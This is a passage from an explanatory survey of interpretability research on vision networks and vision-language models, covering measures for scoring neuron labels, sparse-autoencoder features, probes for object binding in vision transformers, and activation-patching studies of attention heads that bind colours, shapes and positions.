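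Labels from image generators have the opposite weakness. A researcher can generate pictures of a concept and see whether they activate the unit, but this doesn't show which other pictures contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such evaluations can only use measures that fail the missing labels test and favour narrow labels. For example, suppose a feature responds equally to every bird, and 100 of 10,000 photographs show birds, half of them on branches. The label "bird on a branch" has an inverse AUC of about 0.998, although it misses half of the birds.

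Ferrando and colleagues' test for comparing descriptions of SAE features appears to be of this kind, since it relied on generated pictures. The best scores on it are therefore good evidence that the descriptions name something the features respond to, but weaker evidence that they cover everything the features respond to.

Randomly deleting or adding labels is arguably unlike the mistakes people make, since no one describes a unit as "a random half of all dogs". Oikarinen and colleagues addressed this objection for added labels, but not for deleted ones, by repeating the extra labels test with real broader categories. The results were essentially the same. They describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a measure that passes may still be flawed in other ways.

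Cosine similarity, for example, passed both tests but depends heavily on a unit's average activation. If a unit's activation is 1 for a picture that shows the concept and 0 for one that doesn't, the cosine similarity with the label is 1. If both activations are 10 higher, it drops to 11 / √(11² + 10²) = 0.74, although the unit separates the pictures just as well. Correlation subtracts the averages first, so it stays at 1.

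### Units with a known job

No one knows the right label for most hidden units, so it is hard to check whether a score identifies it. In a classifier's final layer, the right labels are known because training assigns each unit to a class. Oikarinen and colleagues used these units to test whether each measure gave correct labels higher scores than incorrect ones. They summarised the result as a number that is 1 if every correct pair of unit and label outscores every incorrect pair, and near 0 for random scores.

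Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, IoU at 0.814 and recall at 0.672. When correlation used the top-and-random sample, it scored 0.661, so choosing the pictures differently lowered the score by more than 0.2 with the same formula.

Precision, which failed the missing labels test, still scored 0.804, almost as much as IoU, probably because most of the wrong labels in this test were for quite different things. Precision works well for ruling out "truck" as the name of a dog unit, but less well for choosing between "dog" and "black dog", which is the kind of distinction people argue about when they name hidden units.

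Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that measures using the full range of activations did somewhat better because no single threshold suits all units. The invented activations for 4e:55 show the same problem, since moving the threshold from 5 to 2 changed the best label. If correlation is the better guide, comparing "V shape" with "cat or car" means recording the neuron's activation on a large random sample of pictures that people have labelled for both. Several hundred V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars would be particularly informative, as would cats and cars photographed from angles that show no V.

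### The choice of pictures

Even a good measure can compare labels only on the pictures it is given, which researchers call the probe dataset. Suppose a unit responds to roads, and the probe dataset has 100 street scenes, each with a road and wheels, and 900 indoor scenes with neither. The IoU is 1 for both "road" and "wheel". Now suppose researchers add 50 pictures of empty roads and 50 of bicycles in workshops. The unit is active on 150 pictures, 150 pictures contain wheels, and 100 do both. The IoU for "wheel" therefore falls to 100 / 200 = 0.5, while the IoU for "road" stays at 1, even though the network has not changed.

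To choose between the two labels, the analyst needs pictures that show one concept without the other, and has to think of both concepts before looking for such pictures. Even a million street scenes would fit both labels equally well if every road had wheels on it. For several years, apparently no one seriously compared "V shape" with other labels for 4e:55. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

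The list of available concepts has a similar effect. If a dataset had labels for cats and cars but not shapes, an automatic method would have to name the neuron "cat" or "car", and either name would be too narrow. The name would get a low score, but so would any name for a neuron with no simple meaning, so an analyst couldn't tell the two cases apart from the score alone.

Testing a label on the same pictures used to find it is also risky, because a property that the top 20 pictures share by chance will fit them just as well the second time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend generating explanations from one dataset and evaluating them on another. Using separate pictures from the same source protects against such coincidences, but not against confusing roads with wheels when the two appear together throughout the source.

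### Dividing a neuron into features

Researchers who regard a neuron as a mixture often try to divide it instead of looking for one label. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that the SAEs could split some polysemantic neurons into features with purer meanings. This supports the view that at least some of the network's neurons combine different things, but it doesn't show whether 4e:55, which is in a later layer, is one of them.

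Whether such a split is an improvement depends on the right label for the original neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on the 100 pictures in a dataset that contain a V shape, of which 40 are cats, 40 are cars and 20 are other things. An SAE replaces it with one feature for the 40 cats and another for the 40 cars. If these are the only cats and cars in the dataset, the labels "cat" and "car" fit the two features perfectly, with an IoU of 1. But for "V shape", each feature has an IoU of only 40 / 100 = 0.4. The split therefore looks like an improvement to someone who believes that the neuron mixed two concepts, but someone who believes that it represented V shapes will see one concept divided between two features that together miss 20 of its 100 pictures.

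Annotators could mark the pictures either way, so their annotations can't show which view is right. A better test is whether later layers of the network treat the cat feature and the car feature differently. If they do, separating the features reveals something about the network. If they respond only to the sum of the two, the split is a product of the SAE.

SAE features also need to be compared with those from an untrained network. Some features clearly reflect what a trained network computes, but the usual summary scores are often not enough to show whether an SAE has found them. This may be because the input already contains many overlapping features, which a network with random weights largely preserves. A photograph has edges and areas of colour before any network processes it. An SAE trained on a random network might therefore yield a feature correctly labelled "vertical edge", but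 the label would not be evidence that the network had learned anything. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with heatmaps that resembled the output of an edge detector.

The comparison with a random network is a separate test from the comparison of labels, because even a correctly named feature can exist in an untrained network. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model learned from training, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know what a picture contains.

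### From what activates a unit to what it does

The measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* all compare a label with the inputs that activate a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues leave out explanations of a unit's effect on the output, so a label could pass all their recommended measures and still be a poor guide to why the model gave its answer. Cammarata has come to think that this effect matters more. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he writes that the better question is "what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out".

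Nanda's doubts also concern neurons' effects. HeadTopics reports his view that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits, as well as what each one does alone. A neuron can contribute to very different results depending on which others are active with it. In InceptionV1, for example, a V shape with fur might count in favour of a cat, and a V shape with shiny metal in favour of a car. "V shape" would then be a good label for what activates 4e:55, but the neuron's effect on the answer would depend on which other neurons were active.

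A researcher could test this by suppressing 4e:55 and recording how the scores for the correct classes change on pictures of cats, cars, pool tables and bullet trains. If all four scores fall, later layers probably use the neuron as evidence of a shape. If only the scores for cats and cars fall, "cat or car" describes its use better, even if every V shape activates it. If nothing changes, other units may carry the same information, since InceptionV1 has many neurons for shapes and poses. Suppressing related neurons together would help rule that out, but the researcher would first have to decide which neurons are related, probably by relying on their labels.

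## Do ordinary vision transformers represent objects?

An ordinary vision transformer, unlike a model with slots, has no built-in mechanism for grouping the patches of one object. It could still learn which patches belong together, because that would help with many predictions. Researchers have tested for this by training probes on its activations.

### Are these two patches from the same object?

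Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, divided photographs from ADE20K, a collection with outlined objects, into 37 by 37 patches. They then trained probes to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object. A probe received only the patches' vectors, x and y, from one layer of a network whose weights stayed fixed. Li and colleagues compared several forms:

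- A linear probe weights and adds the two vectors: σ(w · x + w · y + b).
- A quadratic probe multiplies them: σ(xᵀWy + b), where W is a learned matrix.
- A diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each number in x only by the corresponding number in y.
- Pointwise probes assign each patch to a class or an individual object, then compare the assignments.

Here σ turns a score into a probability. To see why multiplication helps, suppose each vector is a single number, +1 for patches of the car on the left and −1 for patches of the car on the right. The sum is 2 for two patches of the left car, −2 for two patches of the right car and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single threshold separates mixed pairs from same-car pairs. The product is 1 for any same-car pair and −1 for a mixed pair, so a threshold of 0 works.

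In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards. It beat the diagonal version, which suggests that the information is spread over many dimensions. It also beat the class probe, so it was picking up more than an object's class, such as "car" or "chair". Like the quadratic probe, attention multiplies pairs of vectors, so the network could in principle use the information in this form.

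Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs, and a threshold on the distance between the two vectors was right for 77.2%. These are the best results of the quadratic probe:

| Model | Accuracy | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
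| CLIP | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of images. A flexible probe can learn to solve a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. But the same kind of probe scored low with MAE, so most of DINOv2's lead must come from DINOv2 rather than from the probe.

Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire binding through particular kinds of training, but a later result makes this less certain. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained quadratic probes on pictures of two identical blobs placed close together. MAE reached 99.0%, the highest of the seven models tested, so MAE's weakness may be specific to complex photographs.

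### From one car to cars in general

Li and colleagues also made an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it grouped the patches of each object, and in the later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

The loss of position information probably explains part of this change. If two patches look identical, only their position codes can make the network treat them differently, because every other step performs the same calculation on both. A separate probe for patch coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the network discards position information once it is no longer useful, and so loses the ability to tell identical cars apart.

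To study the signal, they assumed that each patch vector is the sum of a feature part and a binding part. They placed four copies of one car in a picture, each aligned with the patch grid in the same way. They then subtracted each patch vector of car A from the matching one of car B, C or D, which should roughly cancel the features and leave the difference in binding. The differences formed three clusters along only three directions, which suggests that the signal occupies a low-dimensional subspace.

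But every patch of car B is also offset from its matching patch on car A by the same distance, so a simple code for position would produce clusters too. Li and colleagues count differences in position as part of the binding signal, so their test can't distinguish a code for which car a patch belongs to from a code for where the patch is.

Whether the network uses the signal is harder to establish. In the middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20, so they account for at most about 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues shuffled the binding parts among the patches at layer 18 and retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the result. The average IoU fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes. DINO's training loss, which measures how badly the network does at its original task,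 rose from 0.618 to 0.675.

They also replaced each patch's binding part with the average for its object, using the correct masks. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.0% but slightly lowered the score for classes, to 43.6%.

Li and colleagues state that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and task performance. Shuffling moves all the information in the directions the probe found, which may include position and class, and losing either would make segmentation worse. Segmentation is also so similar to judging whether two patches belong to the same object that we can learn little from it about whether the signal helps a model count objects or answer questions about them.

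### Binding weakens with distance

If a network represented the whole of a train as one object, a probe should link its two ends as readily as two neighbouring windows. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested this with the same kind of probe. Singal, an independent researcher, measured how the probability of the answer "same" depends on the distance d between two patches of one object:

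P(same) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

The constant a sets the size of the part that fades with distance, λ sets how far that part reaches, and c is a floor that remains at any distance. On COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, so the part above the floor shrinks to 37% of its size every 5.5 patches. The measured probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

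The curves for small and large objects were nearly the same, so distance seems to matter more than size. Singal found the same decline with three kinds of probe, on both ADE20K and COCO, and in CLIP. The value of λ varied with the probe and with how distances were grouped.

The probe's accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of at least 64 patches. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. With a simple measure of vector similarity, that gap was only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so similar appearance alone does not explain the probe's difficulty.

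The probe grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as often as it grouped two patches of the whole. This is correct if the object of interest is the mug, but a failure if the question is whether the model treats the handle as a separate object. Occlusion made almost no difference once Singal compared objects of similar size.

The training data may explain part of the decline with distance, which makes the decline less damaging. Singal balanced the training pairs between "same" and "different" but did not match them by distance. Nearby patches usually belong to the same object, so all three kinds of probe could have learned to predict "same" less often for distant pairs. Singal expects some decline and puts more weight on the floor and the confusion within classes.

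People are also sensitive to distance. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) asked 72 students whether two dots on a photograph lay on the same object. The students were right 90% of the time. When the dots were on the same object, they answered more slowly if the dots were further apart, which fits the idea that attention spreads gradually through an object. A distance effect is therefore compatible with perceiving whole objects, provided that the distant parts are eventually grouped together.

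### Why 90% accuracy leaves room for failure

In Li and colleagues' test, 72.6% of the pairs came from different objects. A probe that classified all of those correctly could reach 90.2% accuracy overall while classifying only 64% of the same-object pairs correctly.

The misses could also be concentrated where binding matters most. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs (the split by distance and the success rates are invented):

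| Pairs | Number | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 726 | 690 |
| Same object, close together | 200 | 190 |
| Same object, far apart | 74 | 22 |

The total is 902, or 90.2%, the same as for DINOv2-Large, although the probe misses 52 of the 74 distant pairs. The average can also hide confusion between objects of the same class. If only 20 of the 726 different-object pairs show two objects of the same class, getting all 20 wrong would lower the average by just two percentage points, even though the probe would be useless for telling one zebra from another.

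### Tests that remove the easy cues

A fairer test compares pairs of patches that differ only in whether they come from the same object, such as the same zebra. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) takes patches from objects of one category in one image, and matches each same-object pair with a different-object pair whose patches are the same distance and direction apart. Without this matching, ranking pairs by nearness alone puts a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79% of the time on COCO. Matching reduces this to 50%, which is chance.

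Across eight vision transformers, the similarity of ordinary patch vectors scored only 55% to 63% on the matched test. The best measures from selected attention heads scored 62% to 81%. These measures used queries and keys, the vectors that a head compares to set its attention weights. The study used labels to choose the heads, tested them on other images, and trained no probe. This is good evidence that some heads distinguish individual objects, and that comparing final patch vectors can miss this ability.

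The study then defined a patch's address as the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. A patch with 0.75 of its attention on column 4 and 0.25 on column 8 has an address in column 5. Patches on different body parts of one person tended to share an address, while identical copies of a zebra had separate ones. Moving one copy also moved its address. This held at layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2 and DINOv3, although Li and colleagues' probe could no longer distinguish identical cars in late layers. Editing part of the query could also redirect the head's attention to another individual.

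Because an address is still a location, two objects in the same place, such as Duncan's box and the line through it, could have the same address. The matched test rules out nearness as an explanation, but it does not show that the heads could separate objects that overlap completely.

Tartaglini and Lepori removed a different cue, the continuous outline of a shape. After training their probes on whole blobs, they rotated the patches of each blob or shuffled their positions within it. Accuracy fell from 90–99% to 81–87%, compared with about 50% for guessing. So the outline helps, but the probes still classify many scrambled patches as the same object when their colour and location fit. Disabling five attention heads that respond to continuous outlines often reduced accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. Tartaglini and Lepori call this evidence somewhat preliminary.

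### Grouping patches and pairing features

Even a perfect same-object probe would not show whether a model represents the square as red and the circle as blue. Swapping the two colours changes the correct colour word for each shape, but not which patches belong to the same object, so the probe's correct answers stay the same.

So in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much a representation Z reveals about which combinations of features are present.

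binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are in the picture, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If the two-shape picture and its twin are equally likely, H(O) is one bit. If Z records only "red, blue, square, circle", H(O | Z) is also one bit, so the binding information is zero.

Huang and colleagues used pictures of 18 objects, with eight possible colours and eight possible shapes, and an uncertainty of 39.9 bits. A probe on the final patch vectors of DINOv2-Large recovered 92.2% of the binding information, meaning which colour goes with which shape. The best probe on the CLS token alone recovered 48.5%. A model that receives only this token could therefore mix up colours and shapes even when the patch vectors contain the correct pairings. Vision-language models usually receive the patches, so their mistakes with such pictures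 need another explanation. Perhaps the language model does not use the information in the patches. Huang and colleagues warn that their probes measure what can be decoded, which the model itself may be unable to use.

### Do models need slots?

Li and colleagues suggest that training could strengthen the binding transformers already have, so fixing binding failures may not require explicit object modules such as slot attention. Singal's results raise a difficulty, because links that fade with distance describe local coherence, which is not enough to establish a discrete object.

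This difficulty is less serious if a model can chain the links. If each patch of a long train links to its neighbours, following the links recovers the whole train. Adeli and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that does this by starting from one patch and repeatedly adding connected patches with similar vectors. Chaining is most likely to fail where two zebras touch, because links are least reliable within a class and one wrong link joins the two animals. The algorithm runs outside the network, so its success doesn't show that the network assembles objects this way.

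A slot provides one vector for the whole object, which later parts of a model can use directly. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether this helps with new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. They gave question-answering models either DINOv2's 256 patch vectors or seven slots computed from them. These are the accuracies on new combinations in scenes of textured objects, where harder training sets contained fewer combinations:

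| Question-answering model | Training set | Patches | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| Small | Hard | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Large | Easy | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Large | Hard | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Compressing the patches into seven vectors without slots lowered accuracy, so the small number of vectors does not explain the slot model's advantage. However, the slot model had also been trained on images from each dataset. On this evidence, slots are most useful when data or computing power is limited, and larger models can often perform well without them. Good object representations alone are not enough for reasoning. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found that on tasks that test whether two objects are the same, transformers can fail either at representing the objects or at comparing them.

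Another argument against slots does not rely on binding inside transformers. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used segmentation models to separate objects before encoding each one. In crowded synthetic scenes, the best slot method had a mean best overlap of 29.9%, compared with 63.8% and 69.7% for two segmentation models. These results suggest that slots are unnecessary for finding objects, but the approach still uses an explicit object module, which is outside the network and was trained on images with object masks. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that choosing the relevant object from many masks remained difficult.

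## Changing attention inside the model to see which words follow

Researchers have to change a VLM's activations to test whether the model uses the information a probe finds when choosing its words, because the probe can't show this. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If copying the output of a few attention heads turns "blue" into "red", those heads affect which word the model produces.

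### A place as an index

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) used patching in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* to study how the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B binds colours to shapes. They gave the model pictures of coloured shapes, each with an unfinished caption, and it had to describe the object the caption left out. For a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the caption would be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the right continuation is "blue circle".

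The results point to three stages:

1. At the words "red square", heads mainly in layers 15 to 17 match the words to the image and retrieve an index for the square's place, "left".
2. At the last word of the caption, heads mainly in layers 18 to 21 attend to the words for the object already described and compute the index of the missing one, "right".
3. Heads mainly in layers 21 to 27 use this index to attend to the patches on the right, and retrieve "blue".

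Here "left" and "right" stand for vectors that Assouel and colleagues call position IDs. A place has the same position ID whatever object is there. If someone asks for the colour of the square, its position ID is "left" in both the original picture and the colour-swapped version, but the model reads "red" on the left side of one and "blue" on the left side of the other. A model can therefore pair colours with shapes without a separate vector for every combination.

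To find the heads of the second stage, Assouel and colleagues used a second picture in which the two objects had changed places. With the same caption, the missing object is still the blue circle, but it is now on the left. Copying a head's output from this run into the original run should make the model read the left side of the original picture and answer "red". If the head carried the colour instead of the place, the answer would stay "blue". They measured the effect of each head as follows:

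effect = (score of "red" − score of "blue") after patching − (the same difference) before patching

If the scores for "red" and "blue" are 2 and 7 before patching and 6 and 5 afterwards, the red score minus the blue score rises from −5 to 1, so the effect is 6. For the third stage, the second picture had a different object in the same place, such as a green triangle instead of the blue circle, and the predicted answer was "green".

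Another experiment changed the index attached to each object. Assouel and colleagues edited the patches' keys, which heads compare with their queries. They used pictures with four objects in a grid and asked for the colour of one shape. For two places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images:

D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. If D is (−2, 2), a key of (3.2, 0.9) at A becomes (1.2, 2.9), which resembles a key at B. The edit does not change the value vectors, so each patch still passes on its own colour. In layers 21 to 28, the edit made the model give the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the two places. It worked far less well in the earlier layers.

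The index still refers to a place, and the experiments did not test objects that overlap.

### When the index is weak

VLMs make more binding errors when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared grids in which colours and shapes recurred with grids in which the objects were more distinct. The position signal was weaker when features recurred. They then replaced the activations at the last word of the caption, in layer 18, with an average from the more distinct pictures in which the missing object was in the same place:

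| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, good evidence that a weak index causes some binding errors. The replacement is not a practical remedy, because choosing the right average requires knowing where the missing object is. The unrecovered half suggests that something else also goes wrong, perhaps when the model reads the object's features. Assouel and colleagues do not know why shared features weaken the index.

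### Where the position signal comes from

A VLM could get its position signal from the image network or compute it in the language model. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found both sources in five VLMs. They showed the models pictures of three items in a row or column and asked, for example, what colour the square to the left of the green one was.

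They first trained linear probes on the patch vectors that the language model receives, to predict whether an object came first, second or third. The probes were almost perfect on new pictures. On background patches, their predictions formed strips in line with each object, so empty patches near the left square also carried the signal for "left".

To test whether the model uses the strips, Cui and colleagues copied vectors from a second picture in which the red and blue squares had swapped sides. The red square stayed on the left of the original picture, but its vectors now came from the red square on the right of the second one. If the model relied on the position signal in the vectors, its answer should switch from "red" to "blue". Copying only the squares' patches did not reliably switch the answer, but copying the surrounding strips as well did. High heatmap scores on empty background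 beside an object could therefore mark information that the model uses.

This result is hard to fully reconcile with that of Assouel and colleagues, who changed the answer by editing only the objects' patches. The two groups asked different questions and edited different vectors, which may explain the discrepancy.

Cui and colleagues next removed the image network's position signal. They replaced each square's vectors with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and replaced the background vectors with those from an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance. In this condition, copying only the squares' patches in the middle layers of the language model did change the answer. The language model had evidently built its own position signal, which serves as a backup.

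If a weak signal causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on 2,687 photographs from COCO, with questions about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. They added the probes' directions to every patch vector:

new vector = old vector + α × probe direction

This requires no knowledge of where the objects are. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma-3-4B and from 60% to 82% for Qwen2-VL-2B. The change corrected 40% and 54% of the errors, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. For these figures, Cui and colleagues chose the strength α separately for each question, which makes errors easier to correct. But they did the same for the random directions, and the gains persisted when they chose α on one set of questions and tested it on another.

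The evidence for what these directions do is stronger than the evidence for their names. A probe trained on left and right corrected 33% of errors about above and below, almost as many as the 35% corrected by a probe trained on vertical arrangements. Cui and colleagues infer that the directions share a general code for order. If so, "left" is too narrow a label for a direction that also corrects errors about "above".

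### Heads whose attention follows the description

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for the attention heads that determine which part of an image a VLM describes. They used comic strips with six panels side by side, which makes it easy to tell which panel a sentence is about. The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B, their main model, has 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32).

They asked the model about each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head gave to every panel at the end of the question. The gaze score of a head is:

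gaze score = (1/6) × Σₖ A(k, k)

A(k, k) is the share of the head's attention that falls on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head that gives 0.5 of its attention to whichever panel is asked about scores 0.5. A head that gives 0.9 to the first panel whatever the question scores 0.9 / 6 = 0.15. A head that gives 0.02 to the correct panel and nothing to the others scores 0.02, because the rest of its attention goes to text. Gandikota and Bau did not rescale the attention within the image, because that would have given the last head a perfect score.

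They called the 100 heads with the highest scores gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip without being asked about a particular panel, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. This is only a correlation, so they changed the attention directly. Before the softmax, they added a very large number to the gaze heads' attention scores for one panel and subtracted it from their scores for the others. The heads could then attend to no other panel, but they could still attend to text.

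Gandikota and Bau tested 500 new strips with each of the six panels as the target, 3,000 cases in all. Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel each answer fitted best. With the gaze heads redirected, the answer fitted the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting random other heads gave 14.6%. Redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9%, because the text became incoherent and the judge counted incoherent answers as failures. Redirecting just five gaze heads gave 36%, and accuracy fell again when more than 100 were redirected.

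How a head's attention changes with the question predicted its influence better than how its attention looks for a single question. Earlier studies had selected heads that give an unusual amount of attention to the image, or whose attention is concentrated in one place. Redirecting those heads worked better than chance but less well than redirecting gaze heads, and only 13 heads were in the top 100 by all three criteria.

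Gandikota and Bau also switched the target panel every 50 tokens while the model was writing. The order of the descriptions closely followed the order of the targets, with a correlation of 0.87. In the example they show, the content of each description came from whichever panel the gaze heads were attending to, but the model kept numbering the descriptions in the usual order. The numbering could mislead a reader, who would naturally take the third description to be of the third panel.

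On COCO photographs, Gandikota and Bau directed the heads to the box around an object and asked what was there:

| Size of object | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 96 × 96 pixels) | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small (27 × 27 to 32 × 32 pixels) | 61.7% | 18.6% |

The control scored fairly high for large objects, perhaps because a model often names the largest object anyway. The gaze heads still did much better at every size, which shows that they can direct the description to places that have no panel frame.

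### Models without effective gaze heads

The same search gave mixed results in other models:

| Model | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
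| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

These are each model's best results after trying different numbers of heads. Some controls scored far below 16.7%, probably because redirecting other heads garbled the text. In those models, the comparison shows that gaze heads can be redirected without ruining the answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether other heads could also steer it.

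Gandikota and Bau conclude that the two LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of heads, although LLaVA-1.5 shows a weaker effect. In these three models, the image network stayed fixed while the rest of the VLM was trained. In Ovis, Qwen2-VL and InternVL, the image network was trained further on the VLM's task. Ovis and Bunny started from the same image network, yet Ovis reached 68.7% and Bunny 8.3%. Gandikota and Bau treat the difference in training as a hypothesis for the results, because the models also differ in other ways, including size.

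### Matching, carrying and reading

Redirecting gaze heads changes which panel the model describes, but does not explain how the model normally finds the right panel. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, giving Qwen3-VL-8B strips of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?"

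They designed pairs of runs so that each kind of copied information would produce a different letter. Suppose the target is the star in the first run and the heart in the second, where the heart is in panel 4. If activations copied from the second run carry "heart", the first run should produce the letter inside the heart in its own picture. If they carry "panel 4", it should produce the letter in panel 4 of its own picture. If they carry the second run's answer, it should produce that same letter.

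This approach separated three main groups of heads:

| Heads | Job | Result of copying from the other run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads, layers 15–21 | Match the word "star" to a panel | Answer moved to the other run's panel in 85.9% of cases |
| 16 relay heads, mostly layers 19–23 | Carry the panel's place to where the answer begins | Moved in 87.5% |
| 32 gaze heads, layers 19–34 | Read the letter at that place | Moved in 74.0% |

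Copying from the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The roles of the binding heads and gaze heads are clearly but not completely separate, since four of the binding heads are also among the 32 gaze heads.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested the binding heads' queries, keys and values separately. Copying the queries of eight heads made the model answer for the other shape in 81.0% of cases, so the queries encoded which shape was requested. Giving eight heads the other picture's keys made the model use that picture's layout in 83.1% of cases. When the binding heads received the other picture's values, which include its letters, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. The binding heads therefore pass on the star's location rather than the letter inside it. The same change in the gaze heads made the model give the other picture's letter in 93.7% of cases.

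The stages are similar to those Assouel and colleagues found in an earlier Qwen model, with one set of heads matching words to places and another reading what is there. Gandikota and colleagues chose their 32 gaze heads by the effect of patching rather than by the gaze score, but 23 are among the 100 heads that Gandikota and Bau identified.

In one variant, similar to the question about the red square, the model had to find "the red star" in pictures that also contained a red circle and a blue star, so neither word alone identified the object. It gave the right letter every time. Copying queries from another run at the colour word made the model choose the item with that run's colour and the original shape in 78.6% of cases. Copying them at the shape word changed only the shape in 85.9% of cases. This is good evidence that the model combines the two words to select one object, at least when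 the objects are large and far apart.

Gandikota and colleagues also tested whether gaze heads are necessary. The model was right in 95.1% of cases when its only access to the image was at the shape word and through the 32 gaze heads at the start of the answer, so these heads are sufficient for reading the letter. But when they stopped only the gaze heads from attending to the image, 88.2% of answers were still right, because information about the letter had already reached the words between the shape word and the answer. When they blocked both routes, accuracy fell to 2.6%. Disabling only the gaze heads would therefore have missed their role, just as occlusion misses duplicated evidence.

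The gaze heads identified by Gandikota and Bau can also attend to the correct panel when the model's answer is wrong. In a preliminary check with all 26 letters, the model answered 98.0% of questions correctly. Most of its errors were letters that did not appear in the picture, such as O for Q. In 97.6% of these cases, the gaze heads were attending to the correct panel, so a map of the heads' attention would not have shown that the model had misread the letter.

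### Keeping track of several answers

When several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to avoid repeating itself. It could track how many answers it has given, which panels it has used, or how far through the panels it has got. Gandikota and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by copying activations at the comma from a run that had already written letters from panels 2 and 4. They copied them into a run that had written nothing and had matching shapes in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6.

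If the activations encoded a count of two, the second run would skip two matches and answer from panel 3. If they encoded a list of used panels, it would answer from panel 1, and if they encoded a position, it would answer from panel 6, the first match after panel 4. With activations from layer 20, the model answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. With activations from layers 13 to 18, it mostly answered from panel 3, as a count predicts, so the model seems to compute a count first and a position later.

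Similarly, when Gandikota and colleagues used photographs and prevented the comma from attending to the name of an object already listed, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

### From what is seen to a word

The gaze heads' output represents a shape that the model later names in the language of the answer. Gandikota and colleagues asked the model for the shape of a coloured marker in English, German, French or Chinese, then copied in the gaze heads' output from a run with a different picture and language. In 82.0% of cases, the model named the other picture's shape in the language of the original question. A separate set of 16 heads controlled the language. Copying their output changed the language of the answer in 95.3% of cases without changing the shape.

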